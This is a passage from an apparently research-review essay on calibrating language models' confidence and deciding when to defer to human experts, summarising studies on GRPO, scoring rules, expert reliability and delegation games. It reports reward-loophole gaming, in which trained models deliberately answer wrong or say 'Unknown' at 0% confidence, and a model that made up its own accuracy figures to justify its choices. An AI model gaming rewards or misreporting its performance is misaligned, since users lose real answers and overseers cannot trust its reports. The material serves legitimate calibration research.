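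- If the event happens, 0.9 scores 0.25 higher than 0.7. If it doesn't, 0.9 scores 1.10 lower. On average 0.9 does worse by 0.15, since 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 = −0.15.
- In a group of two, the division turns the higher score into +1 and the lower one into −1, however far apart they were. The prediction of 0.9 then averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 and the accurate prediction of 0.7 averages −0.4.

The algorithm therefore reinforces the overconfident prediction. The effect is less extreme in larger groups. Once most predictions lie above 0.5, the scores vary more when the event fails to happen, so the division shrinks the heavy penalties for overconfidence more than the small gains. This bias grows as the model becomes more overconfident.

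In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO led the model to predict 1% or 99% for every kind. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when the researchers removed the division by the standard deviation. They then trained Qwen3-4B on laboratory results to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO, 0.036 without the division, and 0.038 and 0.040 with two other common algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. All four had accuracy between 67% and 68%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

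These experiments concern random events, whereas most training on checked answers uses questions with fixed answers. But whether a model will answer a question correctly is also an uncertain yes-or-no event. Using GRPO to train a model to state its chance of being right could therefore make it overconfident, even if the reward is meant to prevent overconfidence.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

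If a reward for correctness ignores what a model says about its confidence, developers can add one that depends on it. The choice of formula matters more than it might seem. Suppose a model has a chance p of being right and states a confidence of q. If it loses the squared gap between q and the outcome, as in the Brier score, its average loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the loss is smallest when q equals p. If the model instead loses the plain, unsquared gap, its average loss is

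p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p − (2p − 1)q.

When p is above 0.5, the average loss keeps falling as the stated confidence q rises, so the best confidence to state is 100%. When p is below 0.5, the best is 0%. For p = 0.7, the average losses are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Squared gap | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

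Statisticians call a formula like the squared gap a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. The logarithmic score is another. The plain gap trains a model to exaggerate, even though it looks like a natural measure of miscalibration. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that one recent proposal rewards models by the plain gap between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Smoothing reduces the problem, because if the measure averages enough attempts to come out near 0.7, a model loses almost no reward by stating 0.7.

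Even a proper scoring rule can reward wrong answers if the model also chooses its answer. Under the squared gap, a model that has a 70% chance of being right and reports 70% confidence loses 0.21 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrongly with 0% confidence loses nothing. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with either the squared gap alone or the logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions.

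Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this by fixing the model's answer before it states its confidence. Training rewards only the stated confidence, using the logarithmic score, so the model can't gain anything by changing its answer. Accuracy on trivia questions stayed at 63%.

Damani and colleagues instead train the answer and the confidence together, giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If a model's answer has probability p of being right and it reports that probability honestly, it scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This score rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Even an unlikely answer scores more on average than the 0 the model would get for deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence.

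The reward that Damani and colleagues use is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. If a test applies every threshold t from 0 to 1, counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence is above t, and weights the points at each threshold by 2(1 − t), then a right answer stated with confidence q earns a total of 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q², exactly as in Damani and colleagues' reward. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that rewards which give a model no reason to fail on purpose are essentially weighted sums of such penalties, with an optional extra reward for being right.

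The loophole returns if the squared gap has too much weight. With double weight, an honest model earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model then does better by failing on purpose with 0% confidence, which earns zero. With a full-weight logarithmic score, the same happens when p is below about 0.65. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with these rewards on questions from which they had removed some of the relevant text. The table shows its accuracy.

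| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the squared gap | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared gap | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The model trained with the double-weight reward gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than the model trained on correctness alone. Some of the trained models exploited a loophole by replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Both flawed rewards drove accuracy to zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems, but the double-weight reward did almost no harm on an easier set, so training doesn't always lead models to the loophole.

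Giving up when confidence is below 50% amounts to declining when an error loses one point, which may be what a user wants. But the reward is the same for "Unknown" and an invented answer if the stated confidence is 0%. A user who doesn't see the percentage would be worse off with the invented answer.

Rewards that make honesty the best policy can still favor caution to different degrees. One may penalize overstating confidence by 20 points more than understating it by 20, while another does the opposite. Tan and colleagues compared eight rewards, ranging from correctness alone to the most cautious, and found that stated confidence generally fell as the rewards became more cautious. The squared-gap reward produced good calibration on the easier mathematics set. However, the most cautious reward reduced accuracy on easy problems in the difficult set from 53% to 33%, although in theory it gave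 the model no reason to fail, so training does not necessarily reach the behavior that provably earns the most reward.

### How far the gains carry over

An expert's questions are unlikely to resemble the training set, so calibration on new subjects matters most. The table compares models with and without training for accurate confidence. Damani and colleagues use a model trained for correctness alone as the comparison, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the original Llama 3 8B chat model.

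| Study and questions | ECE without | ECE with | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, training subject | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Same, six new sets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trivia (training subject) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Same, medical exam (new) | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Same, common sense (new) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

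Calibration became nearly perfect on the training subject but improved less on new subjects, and ECE didn't improve on common-sense questions. Damani and colleagues also found that on new subjects, their model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers, so that its confidence in them added up to more than 100%.

AUROC improved on every new set, including common sense, so the training taught the models something general about which of their answers were doubtful. But AUROC was only 0.66 on medical questions, compared with 0.86 on trivia.

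Damani and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of making the model reason about its uncertainty. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyze its doubts before stating a percentage reduced its ECE on new subjects from 0.46 to 0.39. The model rewarded for accurate confidence reached 0.26 without this analysis and 0.21 with it. Asking a model to reflect therefore helps a little, but considerably less than changing the reward.

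Other methods also had drawbacks. A second model of the same size, trained to grade the first model's answers, had an ECE of 0.07 on the training subject and 0.24 on new ones, and its AUROC on new subjects was only 0.58. In the mathematics experiment, showing the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before reinforcement learning gave the best calibration on new subjects, with an ECE of 0.18, but reduced accuracy on those subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. For anyone relying on the answers, that loss would outweigh the better calibration. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a probe on their model's activations. It matched their reinforcement learning on trivia, with an ECE of 0.02, but its ECE on common-sense questions was 0.48.

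All of these experiments used models with nine billion parameters or fewer. The largest commercial models may respond differently, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' recent reports that would help outsiders tell whether they do.

### What these rewards leave out

Each of these rewards depends on the model's response and whether it is right, and some also depend on the confidence it states. None depends on how reliable anyone else who might answer is. A model could therefore earn the maximum under Damani and colleagues' reward without knowing whether a particular cardiologist would do better.

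A penalty for errors has the same limitation, because the examiner sets the threshold t in advance, regardless of the expert. Under the rule h − p > c, a fixed threshold of 75% gives the right decisions for an expert who is right 80% of the time on everything and costs 0.05 to consult. With an expert who is right 95% of the time, the model will answer too many questions itself, and with one who is right 60% of the time, it will hand over too many.

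A few methods do bring in another party. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe LACIE, which trains a model with a simulated listener and rewards it when the listener draws the right conclusion from how confident the model sounds. The listener only decides whether to believe the answer, so the model learns how others will read its wording but not whether the listener would have answered correctly. The learning-to-defer systems of Mozannar and Sontag come closer to this, since they learn from an expert's recorded decisions, but each one handles a single classification task. Some researchers also train language models on decisions to escalate to a human, which is covered below with the experiments on handing over.

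A model could also be rewarded for judging other people accurately. It would estimate the chance that a given expert will answer a question correctly, and its penalty would be the squared difference between that estimate and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). If the expert's true chance is 80%, the model does best by stating 80%, just as it does best by stating its own chance accurately. But the training data would be harder to get. Damani and colleagues needed only questions with known answers to train a model on its own reliability, because the model could supply as many attempts as they wanted. Training a model to judge an expert would require graded answers from that expert or similar ones, and few doctors or lawyers have answered thousands of questions that somebody else has marked.

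## Estimating how reliable a particular human is

Few experts have a long record of graded answers, so a model usually has to estimate h, the chance that a particular expert will answer a question correctly, from the conversation. The useful information is the expert's credentials, any record of past cases, how hard people find similar questions, and how confident the expert claims to be.

### Credentials and past cases

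A model can use a person's credentials to identify which group they belong to. If someone has measured how often cardiologists read a certain kind of scan correctly, the model can reasonably use that figure as a first estimate of a particular cardiologist's accuracy. But the credential does not show whether she is better or worse than her colleagues.

Models can also give a person's title more weight than it deserves. When Xu and colleagues told three models to answer as an expert or as a layman, the models' stated confidence differed, but their accuracy stayed the same. The experiment measured the models' confidence in their own answers, but it suggests that a label can change a model's estimate of reliability without a change in performance.

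A record of past cases is about the person herself, but a short one proves little. Suppose an expert got 9 of 10 past cases right, and that before seeing the record the model treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After s right answers in n cases, the estimate is then

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2),

which gives 10 ÷ 12, or about 0.83. The expert's true reliability has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.59 and 0.98. If the model itself is right 80% of the time, there is only about a 68% chance that the expert is more reliable.

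| Past cases right | Estimated reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.93 |

A hundred cases would be enough to distinguish this expert's reliability from the model's. But the rule h − p > c uses the expert's reliability on one type of question, and splitting the record by type leaves fewer cases for each. If three of the ten cases were unusual and the expert's only mistake was among them, the expert's record on unusual cases is 2 out of 3, which is consistent with almost any level of reliability.

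The expected gain from handing a question to an expert rises linearly with the expert's accuracy, h, so a single decision depends only on the estimate of h, not on the width of the interval around it. If the estimate is 0.83 for the expert and 0.80 for the model, consulting the expert gains up to 0.03 points. The width shows how easily a few more cases could reverse the decision.

When the record is short, the estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Suppose members of the expert's profession are right about 75% of the time and vary little, so that knowing the profession counts as much as having seen the expert get 15 of 20 cases right. Adding the expert's actual record of 9 out of 10 gives 24 out of 30, or 0.80. The expert then looks exactly as reliable as the model, so a consultation isn't worth paying for.

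Comparing experts' records is also misleading when they see different cases. A specialist who receives the patients other doctors could not diagnose may have a worse record than a general practitioner and still be the better choice for each of those patients.

### Betting on a human or an algorithm

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested how models judge people from a job title and from a track record. They adapted two experiments on algorithm aversion, the human tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's. The main results come from eight models by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, tested in mid-2024.

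The first experiment gave the models only titles. Each model rated from 1 to 100 how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. For flying a plane, for example, it rated a pilot and an algorithm. All eight models trusted the humans more on average, by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 points (Llama 3 70B). The gaps tended to be largest on tasks where people in an earlier survey had also preferred a human, so the ratings may largely repeat opinions found in the training text. The models trusted the algorithm even less when it was called an "LLM agent" and more when it was called an expert algorithm.

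In the second experiment, a model saw ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm for each of six tasks, along with the actual outcomes. It then had to bet 100 dollars on one of them to make the next prediction correctly. One had been right nine times out of ten and the other five times, and the researchers varied which was which. Under the uniform prior, there is about a 97% chance that the one with the better record is more reliable, so betting on it was clearly right.

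The models often bet on the wrong predictor, and their bets favoured the algorithm even though their ratings had favoured the human. The human and the algorithm were the better predictor equally often, but the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when predicting students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and otherwise expressed no preference. When Bo and colleagues labelled both predictors as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the human label caused the bias.

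Model size made a large difference. The table shows the chance that a model bet on the better predictor in a typical task, which Bo and colleagues' regressions estimate from the bets. The last row comes from January 2026, when they repeated the experiments with a larger and a smaller model from each of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families.

| | Human better, smaller models | Human better, larger models | Algorithm better, smaller models | Algorithm better, larger models |
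|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 31% | 68% | 78% | 97% |
| January 2026 | 93% | 96% | 98% | over 99% |

In 2024, the smaller models chose correctly less often than chance when the human was the better predictor. By 2026, the smaller and larger models both nearly always chose correctly, and the remaining advantage for algorithms could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

The newer models' ratings changed as well. The average difference between their trust in humans and in algorithms was close to zero, and it was statistically significant only for GPT-5, which favored algorithms. But all six models rated the algorithm higher than the human more often than expected by chance. The 2024 models had rated humans as more trustworthy but bet on algorithms, whereas the newer models favored algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets.

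The rerun shows that recent models can interpret a track record correctly when the gap is as wide as 90% to 50%. It does not show how they handle a close comparison, such as 9 of 10 against 8 of 10, where they would have to recognize that the difference is weak evidence. Because the algorithm was a third party, the bets also do not show how a model weighs an expert against itself.

### What an expert's own confidence adds

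An expert can say how sure she is of a particular answer, which her title and track record don't show. Her stated confidence helps only if it is higher when she is more likely to be right. A few studies have measured how well confidence matches accuracy for people and models on the same questions.

The best evidence on domain experts comes from *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 405 questions about how experiments in recent physics, chemistry and biology papers would come out. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had no web search. Human experts, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields. The models got between 14% and 26% right and the experts about 20%.

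The experts and the models also rated each question from 1 to 5 for their confidence, its difficulty, and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. The experts got about 5% right on the questions they considered least feasible and about 80% on those they considered most feasible. The models got about 20% right whatever feasibility rating they gave, and were often highly confident on questions where their accuracy was that low. Giving them background knowledge chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about three percentage points but left their confidence roughly the same.

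These ratings can make it worthwhile for a model to consult an expert even when the two are equally accurate overall. Suppose each gets 20 of 100 predictions right, and the expert gives 10 of them the top rating and gets 8 of those right. If the model is equally accurate on both groups, it gets 2 of those 10 right and 18 of the other 90. Using the expert's answers on the 10 and the model's on the rest gives 26 right answers. The real gain would be smaller, because Sehwag and colleagues found that the models also did better on questions the experts rated as more feasible, so the ratings partly measure how predictable an experiment is for anyone.

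*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* reports better-calibrated models. Neuroscientists and models chose between two abstracts, and both were more accurate when they were more confident. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the difference in how unlikely the two abstracts were under its token probabilities, rather than asking it for a rating. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the result fits earlier evidence that a model's probabilities can carry information that its stated confidence does not.

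In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared older models with members of the public. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no reasoning questions from facts in an online database, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the questions in training. Participants recruited online each answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000.

| | Answers right | Average confidence |
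|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% |
| GPT-o1 | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% |

The models' confidence was almost the same whether they got a third or nearly three-quarters of the questions right. People were about as accurate as GPT-4o but only 4 points overconfident, and they gave themselves a 50% chance of being right on about 35% of their answers. These results don't show how lawyers or doctors would do on professional questions, where experience may make them better at judging their own accuracy or merely more confident.

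In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to estimate their scores before and after tasks that included trivia, predicting American football games and Academy Award winners, and guessing what a drawing showed. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's summary for the researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon, reports that both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates, so someone who had expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically guess about 16. The models did not lower theirs and, if anything, became more overconfident. On average, Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 drawings, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

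Bittel doesn't mention either side being shown scores before the second estimate, so people seem to have learned from doing the task. If experts learn this way too, a model should ask for an expert's confidence after she has worked through the case.

People are not overconfident on every task, however. An earlier poster, *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), reports that on football predictions ChatGPT was well calibrated, Google's Bard was marginally overconfident and people were slightly underconfident. Neither people nor models were much more confident in their right predictions than in their wrong ones. On a measure of how closely confidence tracked accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, they scored between 0.05 and 0.24. When outcomes depend heavily on luck, asking an expert how sure she is may add almost no information.

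### Why the more confident party is not always the better choice

A simple way to choose between a model and an expert is to take the answer of whichever is more confident. If both were calibrated on the type of question at hand, their stated confidences would equal their probabilities of being correct, p and h, and the rule would work when consulting the expert costs nothing. It fails when the same stated confidence corresponds to different accuracy for the model and the expert.

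Sun and colleagues fitted a line relating confidence to accuracy for people and for each model. The table shows what the lines imply for people and GPT-4o. GPT-4o seldom stated a confidence far below 90%, so the last row has no figure for it.

| Stated confidence | Share right, people | Share right, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81% | 80% |
| 95% | about 79% | about 67% |
| 90% | about 76% | about 54% |
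| 70% | about 66% | – |

At full confidence, people and GPT-4o were about equally reliable. But when GPT-4o's confidence was ten points lower, its accuracy was about 26 points lower, compared with about five for people. If GPT-4o states 90% confidence and a person states 70%, the rule picks GPT-4o, which is right 54% of the time at that confidence, over the person, who is right 66% of the time.

Replacing each party's stated percentages with its past accuracy at those levels of confidence, as in the table, corrects this problem, but it requires a graded record for both. A table for one expert with four levels of confidence and 20 cases at each would take 80 graded cases. Because of the hard-easy effect, a table built on routine cases may also be inaccurate for difficult ones.

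The expert's confidence also has to be independent of the model's. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let participants revise their answers after seeing a model's. Their accuracy rose by between 5.6 and 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence, initially about 4 points, grew by another 4.2 points when they saw the model's answer and by 7.6 when they also saw its confidence. An expert's confidence after reading the model's answer therefore partly reflects the model's confidence. Asking her first avoids this problem, but it means consulting her before knowing whether she is needed.

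### Predicting which questions people get wrong

A model could try to judge how hard a question is for people before consulting anyone. One way is to assume that questions it finds hard are also hard for people, which works only if people and models struggle with the same questions.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) found that people and models often make the same mistakes in everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with a missing word and two options. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Both people and models often chose "warmer", although they answered correctly when the soup was on the stove. People got 71% of the scenarios right. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly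 the model Gemma 4 12B preferred the right answer. Agreement on individual scenarios was more moderate.

The resemblance was weaker for the models people would be most likely to consult. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% right, well above the human average, but their answers matched people's less closely than those of some less accurate models. Gemma 4 12B, the best match, got only 61% right. If a model finds the soup question easy, it can't use its own uncertainty to predict that a person may get it wrong.

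People and models with similar accuracy can also be unsure about different questions. On the yes-or-no questions that Sun and colleagues used, the correlation between people's average confidence and the models' was only 0.082, so a model could have inferred almost nothing from its own confidence about which questions people found hard. Because people and models were mostly unsure about different questions, dividing the work between them could help, but a model can't work out the division from its own confidence alone.

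Both studies tested members of the public and measured how similar people and models are, which is different from testing whether a model can predict someone's mistakes when asked. A model that never confuses two medical conditions might still predict that medical students often will, because many textbooks in its training data warn against the mistake. To test this skill, researchers would give a model a question and a description of the person, ask for the probability that the person will answer correctly, and compare its estimates with graded answers. The estimates would be useful only if they were better than using the person's average accuracy for every question.

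*SciPredict* offers some evidence on the reverse question of how well experts can judge models. The experts' ratings of difficulty and feasibility were better than the models' own ratings at predicting which questions the models would get right. If the models' ratings did not track the models' own accuracy, they are unlikely to be a good guide to the experts' accuracy on the same questions.

Training might help. Xiao and colleagues trained a general predictor on the graded answers of eight language models, and it also worked on a model that wasn't in its training data. A predictor trained on the graded answers of many doctors might likewise work for a new doctor. But doctors differ in training and experience, so some doctors' answers may not predict another's reliability well.

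### When experts disagree and there is no answer key

So far, h has meant the chance of giving the right answer, which assumes that someone can eventually determine the right answer. On many policy questions nobody can, and researchers often use the experts' majority view as a substitute. A model then counts as more reliable than an expert if it is more likely to match that majority view.

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compares 15 models with the IGM Economic Experts Panel, a group of prominent academic economists who regularly vote on propositions about the economy. The data cover 885 propositions and 45,983 votes by 179 economists between 2011 and January 2026. Each voter chose a position from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. A vote counted as accurate if it matched the panel's most common position.

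| | Average confidence | Votes matching the panel's most common position |
|---|---|---|
| Individual economists | 58% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 61% |
| Grok 4.1 | 84% | 45% |

Most models matched the panel's most common answer more often than its own members did, but this does not make them better economists. Suppose 40% of a panel agrees with a proposition, 35% is uncertain and 25% disagrees. A model that predicts "agree" scores 100%, even if all it can do is predict the most common opinion, while the average economist scores 40%. The scoring counts economists who give any other answer as wrong, even if later evidence proves them right.

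The same problem affects the measures of calibration. Thirteen of the 15 models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the economists' 0.218. Moderately confident economists matched the panel more often than the most confident ones. Gürdal and Torul suggest that the most confident economists often hold minority views. They also found that all 15 models agreed less often with more confident economists, with agreement falling by an average of 1.85 percentage points for each step on the ten-point confidence scale. A model that used the majority view to estimate h would therefore mark down confident dissenters, and it could not tell a stubborn economist from one who had noticed something the others missed.

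Judging experts by whether they agree with the model brings further distortions. On the same proposition, 13 of the 15 models were more likely to agree with a Nobel laureate than with another panelist, by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to the prominence of laureates in the training text, though it could also arise if laureates vote with the majority more often. All the models agreed more with the American panel than with the European one, by 3.2 points in the case of Claude Sonnet 4.6. These differences are small, but they would make a European economist look slightly less reliable than an American colleague for reasons that may have nothing to do with economics.

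The models strayed further from the economists' most common vote when the economists were more divided. They also did worse on recent propositions, but about three-quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how much the economists disagreed, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. Some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, were noticeably less confident on divisive propositions, while Grok 4.1's confidence hardly changed.

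Consulting several models is a poor substitute for consulting several economists, because models agree with each other more often. Two models gave the same vote 69% of the time on average, compared with 39% for two economists. On the most contested third of the propositions, the figures were 61% and 31%. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company. When economists are split, a model can be more useful by describing the split than by estimating which economist is right, since its estimate would mostly reflect how many economists take each side.

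### Whether a model's picture of itself is out of date

To judge whether an expert is more reliable than it is, a model must also estimate its own reliability. Its information about this may be out of date, because it learns about language models largely from text written before it existed. Articles about chatbots that invent court cases or fail at arithmetic describe earlier systems. If the model applies those descriptions to itself, it will underestimate p and defer to the expert on questions it should answer itself.

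This effect could be weak, and other influences may outweigh it. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated its chance of solving programming problems, whereas outdated modesty would lead models to underestimate it. A model could still believe that people generally outperform machines while being overconfident about a particular problem. The models that Bo and colleagues tested in 2024, for example, rated human experts above algorithms but then bet on the algorithms.

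The rerun by Bo and colleagues comes closest to a measurement. Between mid-2024 and January 2026, models went from rating human experts well above algorithms to rating them about equally. The researchers suggest that better reasoning and training text more favorable to AI may both have contributed, but their experiment cannot separate the two. They also asked the models about algorithms in general, so the results do not show whether any model's view of itself lagged behind its abilities.

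To measure the lag directly, researchers would need a set of tests that human experts and several generations of models have all taken. They would ask the newest model to estimate its own score and the experts' score on each test, without showing it any results. If its self-assessment is out of date, its estimates of its own scores should be closer to earlier models' scores than to its actual ones, and the error should be largest on subjects where models have improved the most. Its estimates for the experts should be less affected because human ability changes more slowly, although experts who now work with AI tools may do better than the unaided experts in older studies.

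A developer who has both sets of results can put them in the prompt so the model doesn't have to guess. The 2026 models that Bo and colleagues tested used such records well when one party was clearly better. The prompt should also give the number of cases and the type of question, since "90% correct" could come from 10 cases or 1,000.

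## Experiments in which models choose between answering and handing over

A model with good estimates of p, its own chance of being right, and h, the expert's chance, would still have to compare them and act on the result. Several experiments since 2025 test whether models do this by letting them either answer a question or pass it to someone or something else. The researchers usually fix the other party's reliability or state it in the prompt. The model then doesn't have to estimate h, so the experiments mostly test whether it uses the figure it has.

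### A teammate with a track record

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces the Delegate Game, a three-step game in which a model shares a team score with one other player.

1. The model answers every question alone. This baseline test records which questions it can answer.
2. The model reads a record of 50 other questions from the same source. The record gives the model's own earlier answers, without saying whether they were right, and marks each of the teammate's answers as right or wrong. The teammate is invented, and the model never sees what it answered.
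3. The model gets a new question and either answers it or delegates it. The goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

Ackerman ran the game with 17 models from 2024 and 2025, using 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 obscure factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate had a better record, so they took some account of h. A record of 50 cases is enough to estimate h roughly. If the teammate got 20 of them right, the uniform prior used earlier gives a reliability between about 28% and 54%. But some models rarely delegated even to a teammate that had got all 50 right.

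The harder test is whether models answer the questions they can and hand over the ones they can't. A model could do this partly by recognizing questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for surface signs of difficulty, such as the subject, the length of the question and how hard people had rated it. For models whose token probabilities were available, the controls also included the model's guess at the share of college-educated people who would know the answer. The main measure is the partial correlation between answering a question correctly in the baseline test and choosing to answer it in the game, after controlling for these signs of difficulty.

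The highest partial correlation for any model on any of the four question sets was 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Many models scored significantly above zero on at least one set, but few did so on all four. Newer models tended to do better.

A simple example shows how much a correlation of 0.3 helps. Suppose a model and its teammate would each get half of 100 questions right, and the model keeps 50 questions and hands over the rest. If it chose at random, the team would get 50 right on average. With a correlation of 0.3, the model gets 32.5 of its 50 right on average and the teammate gets 25 of the others, for a total of 57.5. If the teammate were right 65% of the time, the same choices would give 32.5 + 32.5 = 65, the same as the teammate would score alone.

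In the actual game, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 led its team to outperform the stronger member, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. In most other cases the team did substantially worse than its stronger member, so always using the better player would have worked better than the model's choices.

Some of the shortfall comes from weak confidence signals. In models whose token probabilities are available, those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75. To measure how well models used the signal they had, Ackerman replaced correctness in the partial correlation with the spread of the model's probabilities over the answer options. The highest partial correlation then rose to nearly 0.5, so models still left much of the signal unused.

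Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. The models also had general leanings that differed by developer. OpenAI's four models leaned significantly towards answering in all but one of 16 combinations of model, question set and format, and GPT-5 leaned furthest. xAI's Grok 3 leaned towards delegating. In one response it noted that its teammate had got only 5 of 50 questions right, gave the answer it would have chosen, and delegated anyway to see whether the teammate knew. Ackerman suspects that post-training produces these leanings, since models of similar ability differ so much.

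Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions, and the explanations were unreliable. It remembered the teammate's record fairly well but made up its own. It gave its accuracy as 22% in one response, where it delegated, and as 64% in another, where it answered. Ackerman suggests that it either chose figures to match its decision or based its decision on the made-up figures.

Ackerman also ran a version without the teammate, in which models could pass on a question. They gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer. The results were broadly similar, so the Delegate Game seems mainly to measure a model's sense of p, as tests of abstention do. Its other finding about h is that models respond to a teammate's overall record.

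### Changing the expert's accuracy and price

You et al. tested much more thoroughly how models respond to the expert's accuracy h and the cost c. They gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice exam questions, and the models could either answer each one or consult an expert. A correct answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Consulting the expert incurred a fixed fee (0, 0.1 or 0.2 points) plus a charge for waiting (six levels from 0 to 1.5), and the expert's stated accuracy was 60%, 80% or 95%. Each model saw every question under all 54 combinations of fee, waiting charge and accuracy.

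The researchers measured each model's confidence separately, with a prompt that didn't mention an expert, and corrected it to match the model's success rate. They then worked out what the rule h − p > c implied for each question. The table compares the rule's choices with what the models did and gives the range across the seven models.

| | Implied by expected scores | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in asking when the expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, at no cost | +42.0 to +72.4 points | −4.3 to +5.6 points |
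| Change in asking when the waiting charge rises from 0 to 0.1 | −15.6 to −10.1 points | −0.6 to +14.4 points |
| Share of questions on which the model asks when the waiting charge is 1.5 | 0% | 20.8% to 94.1% |

The last row shows the clearest failure, because all seven models consulted the expert despite a waiting charge of 1.5. With that charge, a right answer from the expert earns at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points, while a wrong answer from the model earns 0. Consulting is worse than answering whatever p and h are, so poor self-knowledge can't explain the models' choice.

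Consulting a good expert does produce more right answers, but caring about right answers more than points doesn't seem to explain the models' choices. A model with that aim should ask a 95% expert far more often than a 60% expert, especially when asking is free, yet four of the seven asked the better expert slightly less often. Of the three quantities in the rule, only p had the effect it should have, as the models asked more often when they were less confident. With no waiting charge, they asked on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52.0% in their most confident tenth.

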